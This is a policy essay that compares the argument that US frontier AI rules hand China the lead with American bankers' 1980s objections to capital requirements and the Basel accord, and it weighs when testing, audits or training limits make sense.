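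AI developers have a slightly stronger case than banks for saying that their regulatory costs are also costs to the country. When a bank has to hold more capital, much of what it loses goes to the Treasury or reduces the risk to taxpayers, so the country as a whole loses little. An AI audit takes up the time of skilled people who could have done other work, and the country loses that work. But if the audit delays OpenAI and a customer buys from Google instead, OpenAI's lost sale costs the United States almost nothing.

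In both arguments, laxer rules abroad are also the standard to match. American bankers could point to Japan's lower capital ratio. By 1985 US regulators required total capital of 6% of assets, while the Japanese ratio was 4%, according to the Bank of England's *International Financial Regulation and Stability*. The two countries defined capital differently, so the true gap was less clear than these figures suggest.

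It is harder to show that China's AI rules are laxer. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls them the world's most extensive and detailed, and finds that mandatory registration and testing did not dramatically slow innovation. The rules mostly control content, so an American developer can still complain that its Chinese rivals face little compulsory testing for dangerous abilities. Even if that complaint is fair, a rival's lax rules are poor evidence of what is safe. Japan's banks, for example, were in serious trouble within a decade of leading the world.

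### Good times and bad

Several writers have compared AI with banking, usually to warn of a crash or to propose a remedy used in banking. One comparison starts from *Booms and Busts and the Regulatory Cycle*, a speech by Federal Reserve governor Barr (2025). Barr found that regulation had weakened before the Great Depression, the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s and the financial crisis of 2008. He argued that as memories of the last crisis fade, rules look more like a burden and lobbying works better.

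In *The AI Deregulation Agenda Has Helped Create an AI Bubble*, Sinha (2025) applied this pattern to AI, arguing that safety rules would make economic sense partly because they would restrain unsustainable company valuations. *After the AI Crash* (2026) warns that heavy AI investment and opaque financing could lead to a recession like the one in 2008. The Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* cites that year's bailouts as a warning.

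These writers mainly worry that investors' losses will spread to everyone else, but frontier AI rules address other dangers. Testing whether a model can help make a pathogen would not stop its developer from borrowing too much to build data centers. AI also has no earlier catastrophe for people to forget.

Barr's account of the 1920s is a closer match. Banks moved into real estate lending and the securities markets, but regulators did not adjust capital requirements to the new risks. When the Depression came, about 9,000 of the country's 23,000 banks failed. Barr counts this failure to update requirements as a form of weakening, one that doesn't require repealing a rule. A government that leaves frontier AI under laws written for older software makes a similar choice.

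In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposes that safeguards on AI tighten when capabilities advance quickly, just as bank regulators can raise capital requirements during a lending boom. People who make the race argument want fewer restraints at those times, because that is when a delay seems most harmful.

Appeals for leniency also come in bad times. When savings and loan associations, which mainly lent for housing, got into trouble in the 1980s, Congress and their regulator weakened their capital requirements, hoping they would outgrow their losses. Barr puts the final cost of cleaning up the industry at $160 billion. In AI, President Trump dropped a testing plan in May 2026 because the United States was ahead, and two months later David Sacks argued against regulation because a Chinese model had performed so well. If a comfortable lead and a narrow one are both treated as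 reasons for lighter rules, the conclusion doesn't depend on the size of the lead.

### What military value changes

When Japanese banks overtook American ones in the 1980s, American companies could still borrow from the Japanese banks, and the United States was no easier to attack. But the United States could not rely on Chinese AI to defend its networks during a conflict with China.

The Hoover Institution defends lighter regulation by arguing that the tools that run self-driving cars and supply chains also improve military capabilities. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington*, asks readers to imagine a news alert in late 2022 announcing that a Chinese company had unveiled a powerful AI. Most Americans would, with good reason, have found that more alarming than news that a foreign bank had become the world's largest.

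AI's military value therefore makes the race argument stronger than the bankers' case, but only against rules that slow the models the armed forces would use. Congress could let the military use a model while regulators reviewed it for public release, which would remove most of the military disadvantage of a 30-day review. That exception would not help if training were halted, because there would be no new model to use.

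The military stake also makes mistakes more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race could encourage governments to automate decisions about nuclear weapons. They add that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its systems.

A lost banking market is also easier to win back than a lost AI lead. By April 2000, three of the six largest international banks by market value were American (Simmons 2001, *The International Politics of Harmonization*). The United States has far more computing power than China, so it might also regain an AI lead, but that would be harder if AI were already speeding up its own development. This difference somewhat favors the race argument.

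### Who pays for a failure

Governments insure bank deposits, and central banks lend to banks that are short of cash. Oatley explains in *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation* that this safety net encourages risky lending. A bank keeps the high interest if a risky borrower repays, and society covers much of the loss if the borrower defaults. Capital requirements are partly meant to correct this.

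AI developers have no deposit insurance, so that reason for regulating banks does not apply to them. They do have limited liability, which can have a similar effect. Suppose a developer with assets of $100 billion is about to release a model that has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion. Even if courts make the developer pay everything it has, it can lose only $100 billion, so its own expected loss is $100 million. If it considers only its own money, it will refuse to spend $200 million on a precaution that would remove the risk, even though the precaution would prevent five times that amount in expected damage.

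A bank with thin capital is in the same position. Developers could in principle hold more capital or buy more insurance, but a pandemic would be hard to insure against.

A central bank can stop a run within days by lending money, but nobody can recall a model's weights once thousands of people have copied them, or compensate people who have died. This makes the case for preventive rules stronger for AI than for banks, at least for irreversible harms.

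### A ratio for AI safety

Regulators can express a bank's safety as a ratio and compare it with a required minimum. AI has no agreed equivalent, though Mehta has tried to design one for the models that developers use internally. His main measure, "effective compute-at-risk", is C × A × R. C is the computing power used to train the model, A is a score from 0 to 1 for how independently it can act, and R is a score from 0 to 1 for how many systems and people it can reach. Models with higher results would require stronger safeguards.

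For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, an autonomy score of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5 give a result of 4 × 10²⁵. If another assessor scores the model's autonomy at 0.4, the result falls by half, and there is no accepted way to tell which assessor is right. A powerful model cut off from all other systems would otherwise score zero, so Mehta adds a minimum value for reach.

Mehta's second measure counts the hours that experts spend attacking a model and gives more credit to independent testers with more access. For fully independent testers, 1,000 hours with the model's weights would count in full, while 1,000 hours through the public interface would count as 200. He calls these access weightings placeholders.

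He points out that risk-weighted assets are estimates too, and banks have exploited them. The 1988 accord required banks to hold as much capital against a loan to a company with the best credit rating as against one to an indebted start-up, which gave them a reason to prefer lending to the start-up at a higher interest rate. Banks could also reduce the capital they needed by packaging their better loans as securities. Oatley cites a Federal Reserve estimate that securities used in this way equaled more than a quarter of total assets at the ten largest American banks.

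Regulators can eventually compare a bank's risk weights with the losses on its loans, but they have far less experience with which to correct a score for an AI model's safety. This is a good reason not to make a developer's freedom to release a model depend on one number. It is a weaker objection to audits or incident reports, which don't need a single score and would help regulators gain that experience. Without a measure of safety, people who make the race argument also can't show that their policy gives up little of it.

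### Why fear of Japan produced a common standard

Fear of competition from foreign banks led to shared international rules as well as lighter ones. When US regulators proposed a risk-weighted capital requirement in January 1986, American banks objected that foreign rivals would not have to meet it. The regulators then sought a joint standard with Britain, which led to the Basel accord.

Feldberg, an official at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, explained the regulators' reasoning in *Competitive equality and supervisory convenience* (1990). He wrote that acting alone could have put domestic banks at a severe disadvantage and driven some business offshore. He accepted the bankers' premise but saw it as a reason to negotiate.

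Others saw the accord as less cooperative. Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue that the United States wanted to shift income from Japanese banks to American ones, and that it won agreement only after using its power over financial markets to take away the option of leaving things as they were. Not everyone expected the accord to work, either. In the same issue as Feldberg, the economist Edward Kane argued that it would barely raise Japanese banks' funding costs. He thought their advantage came from Japan's high savings, its protected market for deposits and the high market value of their capital, which a rule about accounting values would not affect.

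Once the leading financial centers had a standard, other countries had reasons to copy it. Simmons explains that banks lend heavily to one another and cannot easily see how safe a foreign bank is. A bank from a country with lower standards looks like a riskier partner, so its government gains by adopting the stricter rule. By the end of 1993, international banks in the main industrial countries held more capital than the accord required, often by a wide margin. More than 100 countries eventually adopted its standards.

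Simmons contrasts this with economic sanctions, where each country that joins increases the profit available to one that does not. Some AI rules would resemble capital standards, and others would resemble sanctions. A hospital may prefer a model that has passed a demanding safety test, so a testing standard could spread as capital standards did. A limit on training is more like a sanction, because if American developers stop, a Chinese developer that keeps going gains more. Simmons expects countries to adopt sanction-like rules only under political pressure, and to need an institution that monitors compliance.

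Market pressure for testing seems weak so far. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results with any release over the past year, according to Concordia, a research group cited in a column carried by Jewish World Review.

### Which conditions hold between the United States and China?

Washington has less leverage over Beijing than it had over Tokyo. Japanese banks needed access to New York and London, but a developer that gives its model away has less to lose from exclusion. Excluding Chinese models would also hurt Americans. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. The article warns that without security guarantees, each country may shut out the other's models. That risk gives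 both countries some reason to offer guarantees.

Advanced chips give the United States stronger leverage than access to its banking market did, but using that leverage is riskier. Letting a Japanese bank into New York gave American banks another competitor, whereas letting China buy better chips in return for limits on AI would give a military rival the means to break those limits. Beijing has also restricted imports of American chips that Washington was willing to sell, so it may not concede much for access.

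The AI case involves few enough parties for a similar agreement. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* counts about two dozen frontier developers in the United States and China, most of them with ties to the state. In the banking case, a 1987 agreement among the United States, Britain and Japan settled most of the matter. But their officials had worked together on the Basel Committee since the 1970s, while American and Chinese officials have barely started working together on AI. After a summit in May 2026, Beijing announced an AI dialogue as a formal result, but Washington issued no matching statement, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The two governments agreed on a communication channel that September.

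Whether the United States and China could verify an agreement depends on the rule. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) suggests starting with open-weight models, because compliance is relatively easy to check and both governments want such models to flourish. However, a test after release can reveal a violation only when it is too late to recall the model. A limit on training would be much harder to verify. The Basel accord had no international inspectors and relied on each country to supervise its own banks. American and Chinese officials are unlikely to accept that arrangement for a technology with military value.

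The Basel negotiators also agreed on what they were trying to prevent. *Scaling and Sustaining Standards*, a case study of the accords, attributes that agreement to earlier market failures. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) describes the major powers as starting to agree about AI's most catastrophic risks. But they have promised little so far. Abiri points out that the only binding commitment in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety was to meet again.

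Under these conditions, a common standard for testing open models or reporting incidents is plausible, but a common limit on training is unlikely for now. Even agreeing on a standard could take too long. Eight years passed between Paul Volcker's first proposal in Basel and the deadline for banks to comply. Oatley warns that governments can delay better rules at home while they wait for a better international agreement. He proposes that countries agree on broad aims, write their own rules and review one another's. A government could then start with inexpensive rules of its own, as the United States did with bank capital, and negotiate over the ones that might lose it the lead.

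Agreement may not last, either. Davies (2025), in *Basel consensus, reforms under pressure by US banks*, describes supervisors as split between fear of overregulation and fear of another crisis, and the United States as moving away from Basel III.

### Does the comparison assume that AI is dangerous?

Someone who opposes AI rules could object that the comparison assumes AI is dangerous in the way banking is. Bank failures are a known danger, and governments tightened capital rules after seeing the harm that followed when banks held too little capital. Barr can cite evidence that banks failed less often in the Depression in states with stronger regulation, such as higher capital requirements. No such record exists for catastrophes caused by AI, so the damage that bankers did in 2008 cannot show that AI developers will cause similar damage.

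The objection is correct, and it rules out using the financial crisis as evidence that frontier models are dangerous. The banking record is better evidence of how far strict rules at home help foreign rivals, and that evidence would be the same even if AI turned out to be harmless. The objection also gives little support to the race argument, which is supposed to hold even if the risks of AI are real.

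Doubt about the danger should still affect how much delay a country accepts. Suppose a rule would make a major AI attack three percentage points less likely if its supporters are right about the danger, and would achieve nothing if they are wrong. A legislator who thinks they have a one-in-five chance of being right should expect a reduction of 0.6 points. If a month of the lead is worth one percentage point, as in the earlier example, the rule is worth up to 18 days of delay. She could reasonably vote for an audit that delays developers by three days and against a two-month halt in training. She would also have a particular reason to require incident reports, which would help her check her one-in-five estimate.
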